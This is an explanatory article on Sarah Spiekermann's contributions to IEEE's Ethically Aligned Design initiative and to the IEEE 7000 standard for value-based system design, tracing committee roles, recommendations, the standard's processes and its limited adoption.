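# Sarah Spiekermann's contributions to IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design initiative

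## Spiekermann's role in the IEEE Global Initiative

Sarah Spiekermann is a professor of information systems in Vienna who researches privacy and the ethics of system design. In 2016 she became one of the leaders of a committee in the IEEE Global Initiative, a programme on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. IEEE, an engineers' association, published the programme's main document, *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD), in three versions between December 2016 and 2019. Spiekermann was also vice-chair of the working group that wrote IEEE 7000, a standard for handling ethical concerns during system design, which IEEE approved in 2021. Both texts are collective work, and more than a hundred people contributed to the first version of EAD alone, so it is not possible to tell from her roles which parts she wrote.

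### Her work before 2016

Spiekermann earned a master's degree in economics at the business school ESCP-EAP in 1997 and a doctorate in business informatics at Humboldt University Berlin in 2001, according to the biography on IEEE's *Sarah Spiekermann* page. From 2003 to 2009 she was an assistant professor at Humboldt and headed the Berlin Research Centre on Internet Economics. For the last three of those years she was also a visiting research professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The Vienna University of Economics and Business gave her a tenured chair in 2009. She researched electronic privacy, disclosure behaviour (what people reveal about themselves, and when) and ethical system design. She came to AI ethics from business informatics, which studies how firms plan and build their systems.

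Her main work on the subject before the initiative was the textbook *Ethical IT Innovation: A Value-Based System Design Approach* (2015). Its method, value-based design, which she later called Value-based Engineering, starts from the values of the people a system affects and turns them into system requirements.

Spiekermann's method draws partly on value sensitive design, Batya Friedman's method for finding the values a technology affects and building them into its design. A short note in the first version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) describes both methods as bringing an analysis of values into system design, in the same order. Senior executives and members of the innovation team first identify the values, perhaps with the help of a chief officer for the task. They then analyse each value conceptually and break it down until they can see where it might enter the system. For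 instance, a team that starts from privacy has to settle what privacy means for its product, such as who may see a record and for how long, before anyone can write a requirement that an engineer could build. The note recommends Spiekermann's book for studying both methods, but does not distinguish what she took from Friedman from what she added.

### The initiative and its two tasks

IEEE is the largest technical professional organisation in the world, with over 420,000 members in more than 160 countries by 2019. Its Standards Association develops technical standards by consensus and had more than 1,900 in force that year. The best known is probably IEEE 802.11, or Wi-Fi. The roboticist Alan Winfield, who co-chaired another of the initiative's committees, said this record was one reason he was delighted by the project. In his blog post *Ethically Aligned Design*, Winfield (2016) wrote that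 most earlier efforts in robot ethics had been national, whereas IEEE had international reach.

Informal discussions began in late 2015, according to *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides by Newman (2017), a senior director of the association. The public launch followed in April 2016. IEEE's press release called the programme the Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems, a name IEEE changed twice in the next two years. In IEEE's *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development*, the association said it launched the programme to get beyond both fear and uncritical admiration of the new technologies, and to show that attention to ethical values would help innovation.

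The second reason affected how the initiative addressed engineers. John Havens, its executive director, wrote in an article for IEEE that many of them found the word "ethics" frustrating because it suggested risk, compliance and whistle-blowing. People in the initiative therefore liked to say that "ethics is the new green", meaning that it could become part of a company's business as environmental sustainability had. In the same article, Havens recommended Spiekermann's textbook for its research on the business value of dealing with ethics early in design. Her approach suited the initiative's pitch to industry, whatever part she had in forming it.

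According to IEEE, the initiative had two main outputs, a series of proposals for new IEEE standards and EAD, a growing collection of issues and recommendations for people who build or regulate these systems. The initiative belonged to the association's Industry Connections programme, in which people develop ideas about a new technology before anyone tries to standardise it, so EAD is not a standard. IEEE also declined to call Version 1 a code of ethics or a policy statement, and labelled its proposals "candidate recommendations".

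A proposal for a standard follows a more formal process. Havens explained that the initiative could only recommend standards, because only the Standards Association can create them. Once the association approves a proposed project, a working group forms and begins to draft. A project has a P before its number until the work is done, so P7000 is the project and IEEE 7000 is the finished standard. P7000 was the first project to come out of the initiative. IEEE had already approved it when Version 1 of EAD appeared, so the document and the standard were developed in parallel. By 2019 the series had reached P7013.

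P7000, titled "Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns During System Design", was to be a process standard, which sets out the steps an organisation must carry out but not the properties its product must have. Its aim was an "implementable process" for engineers, according to the project description reproduced in *Engineering Methodologies for Ethical Life-Cycle Concerns Working Group* on StandICT.eu, a European site on technical standards. Wi-Fi, by contrast, is a standard for what a product must do, since a Wi-Fi device has to be able to exchange data with other Wi-Fi devices. P7001, a transparency project in the same new series as P7000, was closer to the Wi-Fi model because it concerned systems that can help users understand why they make certain decisions.

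A company needs evidence of its own conduct to show that it has followed a process standard. Havens, who chaired the P7000 working group, hoped for a certificate showing that an organisation had analysed the values of users and other stakeholders (anyone the system affects) and had taken care to design for them. But a company could go through every step and still release a harmful product. Havens also hoped to find ways to measure the results, through surveys or indices of well-being, once products made this way were in wide use.

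### The three versions and her offices

The dates of EAD and of Spiekermann's offices are as follows.

- **2016:** Spiekermann becomes vice-chair of the P7000 working group, under Havens as chair.
- **13 December 2016:** IEEE publishes EAD Version 1 for public comment, with sections by eight committees. Spiekermann is co-chair of the Methodologies committee, together with Raja Chatila and Corinne Cath. Havens appears as its founding co-chair.
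- **December 2017:** IEEE publishes Version 2, again for comment, with thirteen sections. The chairs of the Methodologies committee are Chatila and Cath.
- **2019:** IEEE publishes the First Edition, in which "candidate recommendations" become recommendations. Chatila and Cath are still the chairs, and Spiekermann is an ordinary member of the committee.
- **2021:** IEEE approves IEEE 7000.

Sources disagree about Spiekermann's role in the P7000 working group. The biography on IEEE's site lists her as a co-chair. Havens, who chaired the group and was in a position to know, called her vice-chair. An author's biography on a bookseller's site, *Univ. Prof. Dr. Sarah Spiekermann*, also lists her as vice-chair, starting in 2016. She founded a laboratory for privacy and sustainable computing at her university the same year.

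The Methodologies committee's chairs changed within a year of Version 1. In the summary of Version 2, IEEE thanked Chatila and Cath as chairs and did not explain why Spiekermann was no longer one. The summary lists only chairs, so it doesn't show whether she was still a member in 2017. She was a member in 2019, when the final version, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, acknowledged her among twelve contributors to the committee's chapter. Ten of the twelve, including Spiekermann, had also been on the list of fourteen in 2016.

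### Her committee among the others

The Methodologies committee had unusually senior leaders. Chatila, a roboticist at the French national research centre CNRS, chaired the whole initiative, and Havens ran it from day to day. Cath was a doctoral student at Oxford who also worked for the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19. The committee's members included the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh. Spiekermann was not on the initiative's Executive Committee in any of the three versions. Much of the collaboration across the initiative took place by telephone, on what Winfield called "a very demanding timetable", and there was a meeting in The Hague at the end of August 2016.

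IEEE asked the committee to identify tools and practices that would bring applied ethics into the workplace and design. Its chapter is about the people who make systems, and covers what engineers learn at university, whether managers tell them which values matter, and whether they can object to a design. Two other committees also dealt with values. The General Principles committee listed principles, such as human rights and transparency, that should hold for every system. The Embedding Values committee asked how designers could find the norms of a particular community and build them into a machine's decision-making.

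Another of the eight committees worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed human ability across many kinds of task. Its six members included Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley and later a leading researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. None of the six sat on Spiekermann's Methodologies committee. Both committees wanted to address problems early. The safety committee warned that adding safety to a highly capable system afterwards might be difficult, and the Methodologies committee wanted ethics to be part of the design process from the start. But the safety committee was worried about how future systems might behave as their abilities grew, while Spiekermann's dealt with how existing organisations developed products.

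IEEE left the safety chapter out of the First Edition, along with those on autonomous weapons and extended reality, and gave timing as the reason. The Methodologies committee's chapter appeared in all three versions. IEEE also credited the committee with inspiring P7000, which is now a finished standard.

### What can be attributed to her

The committee's chapters in EAD have no signed passages. IEEE warned readers of Version 1 that a name on a committee list indicates membership only, and that members "may not have achieved final consensus on content". The First Edition has a similar caution about the contributors named after each chapter. A co-chair presumably had more say than an ordinary member, but Spiekermann was one of three co-chairs in December 2016, and the lists do not record who drafted what. Her title is evidence that she helped lead the committee when its first chapter came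 out, but not that she wrote any of the chapter's recommendations.

Resemblance to Spiekermann's method is also weak evidence that an idea came from her. Version 1 advises companies to consider having a Chief Values Officer, a senior manager who helps design teams take account of values. IEEE credited this idea to Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer and the initiative's vice-chair, although it closely resembles the chief officer in the note on Friedman's and Spiekermann's methods.

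Citations of her book are stronger evidence, though they need some discounting. The note in Version 1 shows that the committee knew her method and thought it worth recommending, but she co-chaired that committee. The second version of the chapter, IEEE's *Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design*, cites the book again, when she was no longer a chair. It also cites work by Cath and by Jared Bielby, another member. The committee often referred readers to its own members' publications, so a reference to Spiekermann's book is not an independent endorsement.

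The chapter's wording is harder to interpret. In 2016 the committee opened by calling "values-aligned" design methodology an essential focus for organisations that work on AI. A year later it changed the phrase to "value-based design methodology" and called this "the essential focus". The new phrase is close to the subtitle of Spiekermann's book, but she was no longer the committee's chair for that version. She may have proposed it as a member. The committee may equally have taken it from P7000, whose statement of purpose already included "Value-Based System Design", or from common use, since the 2016 chapter also contains "values-based design".

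The case for her influence is stronger in P7000, where she was an officer from the first year and the project's stated purpose used the language of her book. But Havens chaired the group, and its drafts were joint work. Havens did credit Spiekermann by name for one contribution, a diagram he printed to show engineers what an analysis of values looks like, using privacy as the example.

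## What her committee argued in Ethically Aligned Design

In Version 1 of EAD, which IEEE published in December 2016, the Methodologies committee wrote that design methods that include human values "should become an essential focus" for organisations that build AI systems. A company that adopted such a method would examine a product's social costs and benefits during design, and would put serving people ahead of reaching the market quickly. The committee also expected companies to benefit commercially, because respect for users would set them apart from competitors, but it gave no figures. In Version 2 it added a reference to *Firms of Endearment*, a business book about companies that attend to values and outperform their rivals.

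The committee based this claim on its view that design teams make ethical choices whenever they make technical ones, but often fail to notice, or treat an ethical question as one more technical problem. It blamed engineering degrees, which often required no course or practical experience in applied ethics, and managers, who gave teams "too little or no direction" on which values a system should respect. It also blamed the division of work inside companies, where technologists felt responsible for safety but passed larger social questions to other departments, so the people who built a system did not have to answer for its social consequences. The committee cited no survey of engineers or companies for any of this, and in 2016 relied on its members' own judgement.

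### The recommendations

The committee listed twelve issues in Version 1 and made at least one recommendation for each. It grouped the issues under education, business practices and lack of transparency.

To address the gap in training, the committee wanted ethics to be a core subject for engineers in every degree, rather than one course in the philosophy department. It wanted universities to teach ethics throughout their technology, arts and humanities programmes, and schools to start earlier. In Version 2 it asked accreditation bodies, which decide whether a degree meets professional standards, to reinforce this. It also wanted specialists in intercultural ethics to take a leading role on the committees that advise engineers and policymakers, because cultures understand values such as privacy differently.

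To address the lack of direction from managers, the committee proposed that companies create senior posts, such as a Chief Values Officer, for ethicists, lawyers, marketers or others who could put ethically aligned design into practice. In the chapter IEEE published a year later, the committee added that this officer should show engineering teams methods for considering values. The officer would not take over responsibility for the result, because "all members of an innovation team will need to act responsibly". Without this shared responsibility, engineers could refer every ethical question to the Chief Values Officer, just as they already referred social questions to the legal department.

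The committee also thought that engineers had neither the habit nor the authority to question a design on ethical grounds. It wanted employers to make such questioning an ordinary part of the job, so that concerns came up before anyone had to become a whistle-blower. It expected new codes of conduct to help people speak in an atmosphere of trust. In Version 2 the committee explained that engineers often kept quiet because colleagues might see an ethical concern as a threat to the schedule, so companies needed to find ways to reward value-based design.

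The committee recommended that technologists ask stakeholders for their practical knowledge and build on it. An occupational therapist who works with a patient every day may know things about the right shape, sound or dialogue for a care robot that its designers do not. Most of the committee's examples were professionals who work alongside a system. The recommendation offers little to stakeholders who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as applicants rejected by a bank's software.

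The remaining recommendations were about opacity. Engineers often failed to record a system's limits and assumptions, or even what data it processed. The committee wanted them to document data flows, performance, limitations, risks, the ethical values prominent in the engineering, and evidence of compliance. It wrote that engineers "should be required" to do this, but did not specify whether the requirement would come from an employer, a regulator or a professional body.

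The plan for independent review had a similar gap, because the committee did not say who should found the international body it proposed. This body would check whether products meet ethical criteria, both at release and as they change afterwards. The committee's examples were cars that download new parking software and Jibo, a companion robot that was supposed to watch children. No organisation could approve or restrict either. The committee pointed to Andrew Tutt's proposal for an "FDA for algorithms", named after the US agency that approves drugs, and asked governments to fund research on how such reviews could work.

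Black-box components are software that developers use without fully understanding how it works. The committee counted deep learning, the technique behind many advances in AI, as a growing source of them. It told engineers to use such components only "with extraordinary caution and ethical care", to assess the risks and reduce them where possible, and to keep a record, like an aircraft's flight recorder, of what the system computed. Responsibility for errors and harm would stay with the people who designed, built, tested and used the system.

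### The summary of Spiekermann's method

Most of these recommendations name something an organisation should have. The closest Version 1 comes to a design method is a short note on Friedman's and Spiekermann's approaches. The note describes how executives and the innovation team identify the values and then break them down for the system. The committee included it as further reading on how to bring engineers and ethicists together, rather than as a recommendation.

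For a companion robot like Jibo, the executives and designers might name children's safety and privacy as the values at stake. To analyse privacy, they would have to ask whom a child needs privacy from, which could include the parents as well as the manufacturer. In designing the system, they would then have to decide whether the robot should store video and who can watch it. But keeping children safe may require the same video that protecting their privacy rules out, and the note has no advice on how to settle such a conflict.

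The note also leaves the company's own people to choose the values. It does not mention stakeholders, although Spiekermann's method starts from their values and, a few pages later, the committee recommended consulting them. On its own, the note gives an incomplete account of her approach.

Alongside Spiekermann's method, the committee described one from a human rights group in the Internet Research Task Force, which studies the internet's technical design. The group takes its values from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, divides each right into components, and matches these to technical concepts in internet protocol design. Engineers who use this method start with a ready-made set of values, whereas a team using Spiekermann's has to work out which values matter for its product. The committee listed both methods as further reading and did not compare them.

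### From Version 1 to the First Edition

The committee added two issues in Version 2, which brought the total to fourteen. One was research ethics. The boards that review research at universities and hospitals lacked expertise in AI, and the rules on research with human subjects could exclude AI projects on technicalities. The committee asked IEEE to work with national agencies and international organisations to develop standards for such research. The other issue was how to fit value-based design into a company's culture. The committee advised companies to study their own design processes for moments when engineers could raise ethical questions, and to hold formal reviews when they saw a known warning sign, such as data about children.

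The committee cut the note on Spiekermann's method from Version 2 and kept only the reference to her book. She was no longer a co-chair, but the cut is weak evidence that it had turned away from her approach, because the committee also reduced the description of the human rights group's method to a single line and strengthened its claim for value-based design.

In the First Edition, which IEEE published in 2019, the committee kept all fourteen issues but changed their order and much of the advice.

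| | Version 1 (2016) | Version 2 (2017) | First Edition (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Value-based design | "an essential focus" | "the essential focus" | The way to put ethical and legal norms into practice |
| Spiekermann's method | Short summary and her book | Her book | Her book; P7000 listed separately |
| Chief Values Officer | An example of a new kind of leader | "A promising way" to keep values on the agenda | "One potential way", alongside more in-house ethicists |
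| Ethical content of documentation | Values prominent in the engineering | The same | "Behaviors and practices" prominent in the engineering |
| Black-box components | Assess the risks; use with extraordinary caution | The same, with a preference for systems that can explain their conclusions | Assess the risks; carry out ethical due diligence before deployment |

The new wording on documentation is a loss for value-based design. If a team does not record which values it chose, an outsider will struggle to check whether the system reflects them. The committee gave no reason in its chapter for the change.

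The committee also criticized engineers less and companies more in the First Edition than in Version 2. In Version 2 it had written that design teams "too often fail" to explore ethical considerations thoroughly, and in the First Edition it wrote that they "do not always" do so. It now warned that competition for profit and market share can lead corporations to put growth ahead of ethics. Its additions were mostly checks on companies. It wanted them to add "ethics filters" to their processes, stages at which they consider ethical questions before developing a product further. It also recommended exploring assessments of a system's effects on human rights, with public consultation and published results.

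### Whether a design team could follow it

An organisation that followed the chapter would have an ethics board, trained engineers, good records and perhaps a Chief Values Officer, but it would not know in what order to do things. The committee did not say how a team should find the values at stake in a particular product, rank them or decide that the analysis is complete. The builders of the children's robot would learn that they should consult people with practical experience and document their data flows, but not how to choose between safety and privacy.

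The committee left this open because organisations differ in structure and culture, so it saw "no universally prescribed models" for raising ethical questions during design, as it wrote in Version 2. A small team with short, informal meetings may need to time and structure these discussions differently from a large company. But both still have to identify values and turn them into requirements, and a common procedure could help them do that. The committee came closest to offering one when it suggested reviews at the transitions between discovery, prototyping, release and revision.

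IEEE saw more practical use in the document. In an introductory chapter of the First Edition, IEEE suggested that readers go through the issues and recommendations with their own product in mind, as "a simple form of impact assessment". This would help a team notice a problem it had overlooked, but would not help resolve it.

Some readers had complained about practicality before the First Edition came out. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, a collection of public comments on Version 2, includes one from Karen Rivoire, who had worked in marketing and human resources for companies such as Unilever and Sony. She welcomed the committee's emphasis on leadership but wrote that appointing a single Chief Values Officer "is not the solution". She thought a page of simple questions would change behaviour more effectively than a full report.

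Emil Vlad, an engineer, called the chapter's intent noble in theory but "unrealistically difficult" to apply. He proposed that suppliers make their systems as ethically neutral as possible and let users set the values, just as a knife's owner decides whether to use it for good or bad. The committee opened its chapter in the First Edition with the opposite view, that "technology is not neutral". Even under Vlad's proposal, designers would still have to make ethical choices, because someone has to decide which values a user can change. It is harder to answer his comment that guidelines for documenting complex systems already existed, but the records were often missing or inaccurate because companies put schedule and cost first.

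Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues in Finland made a similar criticism in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), writing that the initiative had not yet produced specific tools or methods for practitioners to implement EAD. They also interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI. All six agreed that considering ethics was useful, but all six said their development practices did not take it into account. All five companies had concerns about whether developers could understand their systems, but only three had taken clear action. One respondent avoided the word "ethics" because everyone understood it differently, a habit the committee had described in Version 1. The interviews support the committee's diagnosis, though the sample is very small. They do not test EAD itself, because the researchers did not compare companies that used the document with companies that did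 not.

*AI Ethics in Industry* (2019), a paper from the same group, predicts that companies are unlikely to adopt EAD on a large scale. It bases this on research which found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a computer scientists' organisation, had little effect on developers' work. According to *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), a recent version of EAD itself acknowledged that guidelines for AI would probably have little effect either. This is a reasonable inference from a similar case, but *AI Ethics in Industry* makes clear that nobody had data on AI guidelines to confirm it.

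Marc Böhlen, a professor of media study who contributed to the initiative's work on well-being, worried about what would happen if companies did use the document. In openDemocracy's *Industry standards won't give artificial intelligence a conscience*, an interview that appeared before the First Edition, he complained that the document fell short of its ambition and that there was pressure to publish too fast. His example was a care robot with a button that makes it explain its last action. The robot could reply that it did what its programmers told it to do, which would satisfy a checklist without helping the user. At worst, he thought, companies could comply with vague rules and then sell questionable products under a seal of approval. His example concerned transparency, not the Methodologies chapter, but the chapter's recommendations are open to the same objection, because a company can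 appoint a Chief Values Officer and give that person no influence over its products.

IEEE argued that critics had misunderstood the document's purpose. Kayser-Bril reported in *Ethical guidelines issued by engineers’ organization fail to gain traction* that AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, asked Facebook, Google and Twitter in June 2019 how they would implement EAD's general principles. Google replied vaguely and Facebook did not reply. Twitter agreed with the principles, but the main change it had made predated them. Konstantinos Karachalios, managing director of the IEEE Standards Association, told Kayser-Bril that this was the "wrong question". He said the principles were meant to educate engineers and shape policy, unlike a technical standard such as Wi-Fi, which companies can implement quickly. He considered them a success because the OECD, an organisation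 of mostly rich countries, had based its own AI principles closely on them.

Karachalios was right that EAD is not a standard, and its influence on the OECD is a real result. But his reply does not answer the criticism of the Methodologies chapter, which was meant to change how companies design products. IEEE had also presented the whole document as a key reference for the work of technologists, who needed something they could use.

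The initiative later offered companies more practical help in IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design for Business*, which quotes the First Edition's chapter several times. It gives advice on how to recruit a core team, win over product managers and change existing design practices. Its list of things to document is much more specific than the committee's and includes who should not use a product, which incidents have occurred and what the team decided at each milestone. Most of the advice is about building support for ethics inside a company, however, and it does not explain how to turn a chosen value into a system requirement. The Methodologies committee had already pointed to P7000 for this in the First Edition. It listed the project, still a draft in 2019, among the resources on ethics teaching and said it would give companies processes for bringing values into their work.

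## How the P7000 project became a process standard

P7000 began after the IEEE Global Initiative but before the initiative had published anything. The initiative started in April 2016, and P7000 received formal authorisation on 30 June, according to IEEE (2021). The IEEE Computer Society, which sponsored the project, announced it on 20 September in *IEEE-CS Sponsors IEEE and IEEE-SA's New Project Defining Model Processes* (2016). The working group's first meeting was due that month in Piscataway, New Jersey. The initiative published Version 1 of EAD in December.

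People at IEEE sometimes described this the other way round. In an article for IEEE, Havens wrote that the P7000 series was "based on Ethically Aligned Design". P7000 itself cannot have been based on the published document. It may have been based on the discussions behind the document, since IEEE credited the Methodologies committee with inspiring the project. But the project was authorised less than three months after the initiative was launched, so the basic idea for P7000 probably existed before the committee had written much.

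In *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), an article she wrote for Technology and Society after the standard came out, Spiekermann named her own textbook, *Ethical IT Innovation*, as a source for that idea. She recalled that the book was the starting point at the kick-off in 2016. Besides value sensitive design, it already drew on participatory design, in which future users help to design a system, and on methods that start from a risk assessment. The Methodologies committee also recommended the book in EAD, so it influenced both EAD and the standard.

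This is her own account, but it fits the wording of P7000's stated purpose. In Standards University's *Ethically Aligned Standards* (2017), Yatin Trivedi, who edited an IEEE magazine on standards education, also wrote that some of the new projects' guiding principles came from her research.

### The early project

Under Havens and Spiekermann, the working group set out to give companies a method for turning ethical concerns about a technology into "values for corporate technology strategy". Teams would analyse these values conceptually, study at length what was feasible, and use the results to refine the system's requirements. An early IEEE scope statement listed stakeholder involvement and Friedman's value sensitive design among the topics the process was expected to cover.

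The privacy diagram that Havens printed came from Spiekermann's book. He used it to introduce "value dams", the obstacles that keep people from realising a value important to them. For instance, a patient who cares about privacy may refuse to use a health app that passes her records to an insurer. If engineers find this dam before they build the app, they can change where the data goes.

Havens also wanted to correct an assumption that P7000 would favour one school of moral philosophy. He expected teams to apply several, both to find stakeholders' values and to decide which to address first. Spiekermann (2017) took a similar view in *IEEE P7000*, the abstract of a keynote for a conference in Gothenburg, promising to show how teams could get values and design ideas from utilitarianism (which judges actions by their consequences), duty ethics and virtue ethics. The finished standard includes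 all three theories and also recommends that teams consult the ethical traditions of local cultures.

She called herself co-chair in that abstract, but the membership list in the finished standard confirms that she was vice-chair. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC later reissued the standard as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). When the standard was finished, Havens was no longer chair. The list names Ali Hessami, a systems engineer, as chair and includes a separate acknowledgment of Havens's contributions. Spiekermann remained vice-chair until 2021, so she served under both men.

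### From surveys to a seventh draft

The working group first surveyed its members twice about what they expected of the standard, and also heard from industry and invited experts. It then decided that the standard should not be mainly about "better AI" or ethical algorithms because, as Spiekermann put it, this would have considerably reduced its mission. The resulting standard, IEEE 7000, is broader than the initiative that proposed it, and a team can apply it to systems that contain no AI, such as a payroll system.

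Because of this decision, IEEE 7000 gives teams that build AI no specific guidance on how to design algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy. A company with a hiring algorithm can use the standard to work out what fairness means to applicants and recruiters, but it has to look elsewhere for ways to measure or improve the algorithm's fairness.

Many members of the group stressed that engineers lacked the time and autonomy to work on values, much as the Methodologies committee had argued in EAD. A process standard can do little about this. The introduction to IEEE 7000 lists enough time and resources among the conditions that make the standard easier to apply. But the introduction is not formally part of the standard, so it does not require companies to provide either.

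The group addressed what it called "the two-domain problem", the gap between the people who manage innovation and those who engineer the product. Managers decide what a product is for and whom it should attract, and engineers then work from a list of functions. If a manager promises that a children's robot will respect privacy, that requirement may never be added to that list. The group wanted a single product roadmap with both functional and ethical requirements. It modelled its processes on ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, an existing standard for the life cycle of systems, so that they would fit with what engineers already did.

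Spiekermann says in the IEEE magazine Technology and Society that she wrote "the very first draft" of the standard in the summer of 2017. This is the most specific claim about her authorship of any text connected with the initiative. She thanked two other members of the group for commenting on the article before it was published, so colleagues had a chance to object. Writing the draft may explain why she was no longer co-chair of the Methodologies committee by that December.

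Four subgroups then reviewed the draft, working on the order of the processes, control over data when a system depends on other companies' services, risk-based design, and the ethical foundations. The subgroup on processes had to reconcile the standard with agile development, in which programmers build software in short cycles and revise their plans as they go. Agile teams try to keep early planning and paperwork light, while the standard requires a proper phase for finding values and a record of the results. Language was also a problem, because engineers do not usually know terms such as "personal maxims".

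A new draft was ready in 2018. The group tried it out in case studies and spent two more years revising it and answering over a thousand comments from three ballots. IEEE approved the seventh draft on 16 June 2021 and published it on 15 September.

Spiekermann counted 154 experts who took part at some point, 34 of them as members of the working group. The standard itself lists 43 members, including the officers. Seventy-seven people joined the final ballot, and 93% approved the text. Eighteen of the 77 were also in the working group, so they were voting on their own work. Without them, approval would still have been about 90%, assuming that nobody abstained. The ballot shows broad agreement among volunteers, but it is not evidence that the method works. IEEE warns that it does not independently test the soundness of the judgments in its standards.

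*Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design*, from Spiekermann's university, WU Vienna, calls the standard the result of a five-year project "led by" her, though she was never formally the chair. Her claim to leadership rests on the textbook and the first draft, which went through six further drafts and a thousand comments before approval. She also shares credit for one of the standard's central concepts, the ethical value requirement, which by her own account she developed with Ruth Lewis, an Australian IT consultant in the group.

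### The five processes

IEEE 7000 has four main processes and one that supports them.

1. In Concept of Operations and Context Exploration, the team describes how the system will work, where people will use it and whom it will affect.
2. In Ethical Values Elicitation and Prioritization, the team finds out which values are at stake for these people and ranks them.
3. In Ethical Requirements Definition, the team writes ethical value requirements, which state what the system or its operator must do for the chosen values to be realised.
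4. In Ethical Risk-Based Design, the team looks for ways in which the design could fail to meet these requirements and chooses measures to prevent this.
5. In Transparency Management, the team records its decisions and shares information about them while the other work goes on.

The standard's processes require a system with a specific use. Its examples of a good fit are a care robot for a nursing home and an AI chat system for medical advice, language teaching or music recommendations. A generic camera system or a computer chip is a poor fit because its makers do not know who will use it or for what. The same limit probably applies to the general-purpose language models that have spread since 2021. A company that turns such a model into a medical adviser can follow the standard, but the model's developer would struggle to list the stakeholders.

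The processes do not prescribe what is ethical. The working group acknowledged that using them "cannot guarantee" an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral abilities and choices of the people involved. The group also left health, security and safety largely to other standards that already cover them in detail.

Spiekermann wanted teams to explore values from the bottom up rather than begin with a list. The standard nevertheless has an annex of typical ethical values. The annex is informative, which means that a company can ignore it and still conform. Its presence suggests that the group thought a list could help, as long as it did not replace the search for values in each case.

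### Compared with the EAD chapter

The standard and the Methodologies chapter deal with many of the same problems. The table compares their texts, but it cannot show that the working group took anything from the chapter, because the two groups worked at the same time, shared some members and knew the same book.

| | Methodologies chapter in EAD | IEEE 7000 |
|---|---|---|
| Who determines the values | Senior executives and the innovation team, in the 2016 note on Spiekermann's and Friedman's methods | Project teams, stakeholder groups and the organisation's leaders |
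| Stakeholders | Mainly professionals who work alongside a system | People affected directly or indirectly |
| Documentation | Data flows, limits and risks; prominent values until 2017 | Each value, traced from the first concept to the design |
| Chief Values Officer | A suggested senior post | Roles in the project team |
| Outside review | A new international body | Information for auditors and "potential certifiers" |
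| Raising concerns | Codes of conduct and encouragement from employers | No advice for whistle-blowers |

The largest difference is in who determines the values. Under IEEE 7000, stakeholder groups take part alongside the company's own people. These groups include indirect stakeholders, such as bank customers rejected by software, for whom the chapter had little to offer. Leaders still have a say, however, and the standard refers to communication with "selected stakeholders", so the company can influence the outcome by choosing whom to ask.

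Stakeholder involvement was already in P7000's early scope statement, so the dates do not support the idea that the working group learned it from EAD's weaknesses. The note in EAD was an incomplete summary of Spiekermann's method.

On this point, the standard is closer to another committee's chapter of EAD than to her own committee's. *Embedding Values Into Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, a chapter of Version 1, said that no universal set of values would suit every system. It advised designers to include stakeholders throughout the engineering process, rank the values at stake, and give reasons for the ranking that an outsider could follow. But the chapter was about a machine's own decisions, and it favoured the values shared by larger stakeholder groups, a rule that the standard's opening clauses do not contain. Little can be inferred from the resemblance, because people across the initiative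 had similar ideas, including some who were not on Spiekermann's committee.

The standard goes further on documentation than any version of the chapter, because a team has to be able to trace a value through the requirements and into the design. Spiekermann and Till Winkler, another member of the working group, described a "value register" for this purpose in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022). The register records why a team prioritized one feature over another and whether tests confirmed that the system delivered the value. If an unexpected effect turns up later, the team can add it to the register and repeat the analysis.

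The Chief Values Officer does not appear in the standard's table of contents or opening clauses, and the roles in its clause on key roles belong to the project team. According to its introduction, the standard works best when top management takes responsibility for the product. This is close to the warning in EAD that a company should not delegate ethical responsibility to one officer. Spiekermann and Winkler similarly wrote that a company cannot outsource ethical engineering to its compliance, risk management or corporate social responsibility departments.

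The standard could not establish the international review body because a working group has no power to found one. IEEE 7000 is voluntary. A company that follows it can open its value choices to auditors, certifiers or government agencies, but the standard does not require any of them to examine those choices. The word "potential" before "certifiers" suggests that the certification Havens had hoped for in 2017 was still some way off in 2021.

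### Adoption and use

ISO and IEC adopted the standard through a fast-track procedure. Voting on the final draft ran from 20 May to 7 October 2022, and they published it in November as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. It is IEEE's 2021 text with a new cover and foreword. The British Standards Institution published it as a British Standard, *Systems and software engineering. Life cycle management* (2023), and lists it as current.

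No revision is under way. IEEE lists IEEE 7000 as an active standard and shows no current projects for its working group, which Hessami still chairs. IEEE reviews its standards at least every ten years, so the next review is due by 2031. Anyone can download the IEEE version for free, which removes one obstacle for small companies.

Documented uses are few, and several are in or near Vienna. The 2026 encyclopedia article *Value-based engineering* lists the city's citizen platform Mein Wien, a training provider's new business software, and an ethical assessment of cultured meat and seafood. According to the article, not all uses are known because companies rarely publish how they design their products.

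*The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applies Spiekermann's method to an existing chatbot that gives career advice. The researchers used the method to identify which values matter in such conversations and how the chatbot undermined them, then built a coding scheme from the results for further analysis. The study shows that the part of the method for finding values can be useful after a product has been built, but the researchers did not take a new product through all five processes.

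The most detailed commercial example comes from msg Plaut, an Austrian IT consultancy. Svenja Schröder, its head of requirements engineering, described the project in IEEE Europe's interview *IEEE 7000 in practice*. The client, Austria's largest private provider of educational services, wanted new software to run its business, with a built-in AI assistant. The consultancy held a series of workshops based on IEEE 7000 before the design was settled, and brought in the client's works council, which represents employees. Schröder thought the workshops uncovered risks early and built trust, and the client valued them as a place to voice its worries. She gave no example of a requirement or feature that changed because of them.

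## Why Spiekermann argues that lists of principles are not enough

Shortly before IEEE 7000 came out, Spiekermann (2021) argued in *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* that complying with a value list does not make a system ethical, so companies that already had ethical principles would still need a process. A value list is a set of general principles that someone draws up before examining a particular system. She cited an analysis of 84 such lists, in which the most common values were transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, accountability and privacy.

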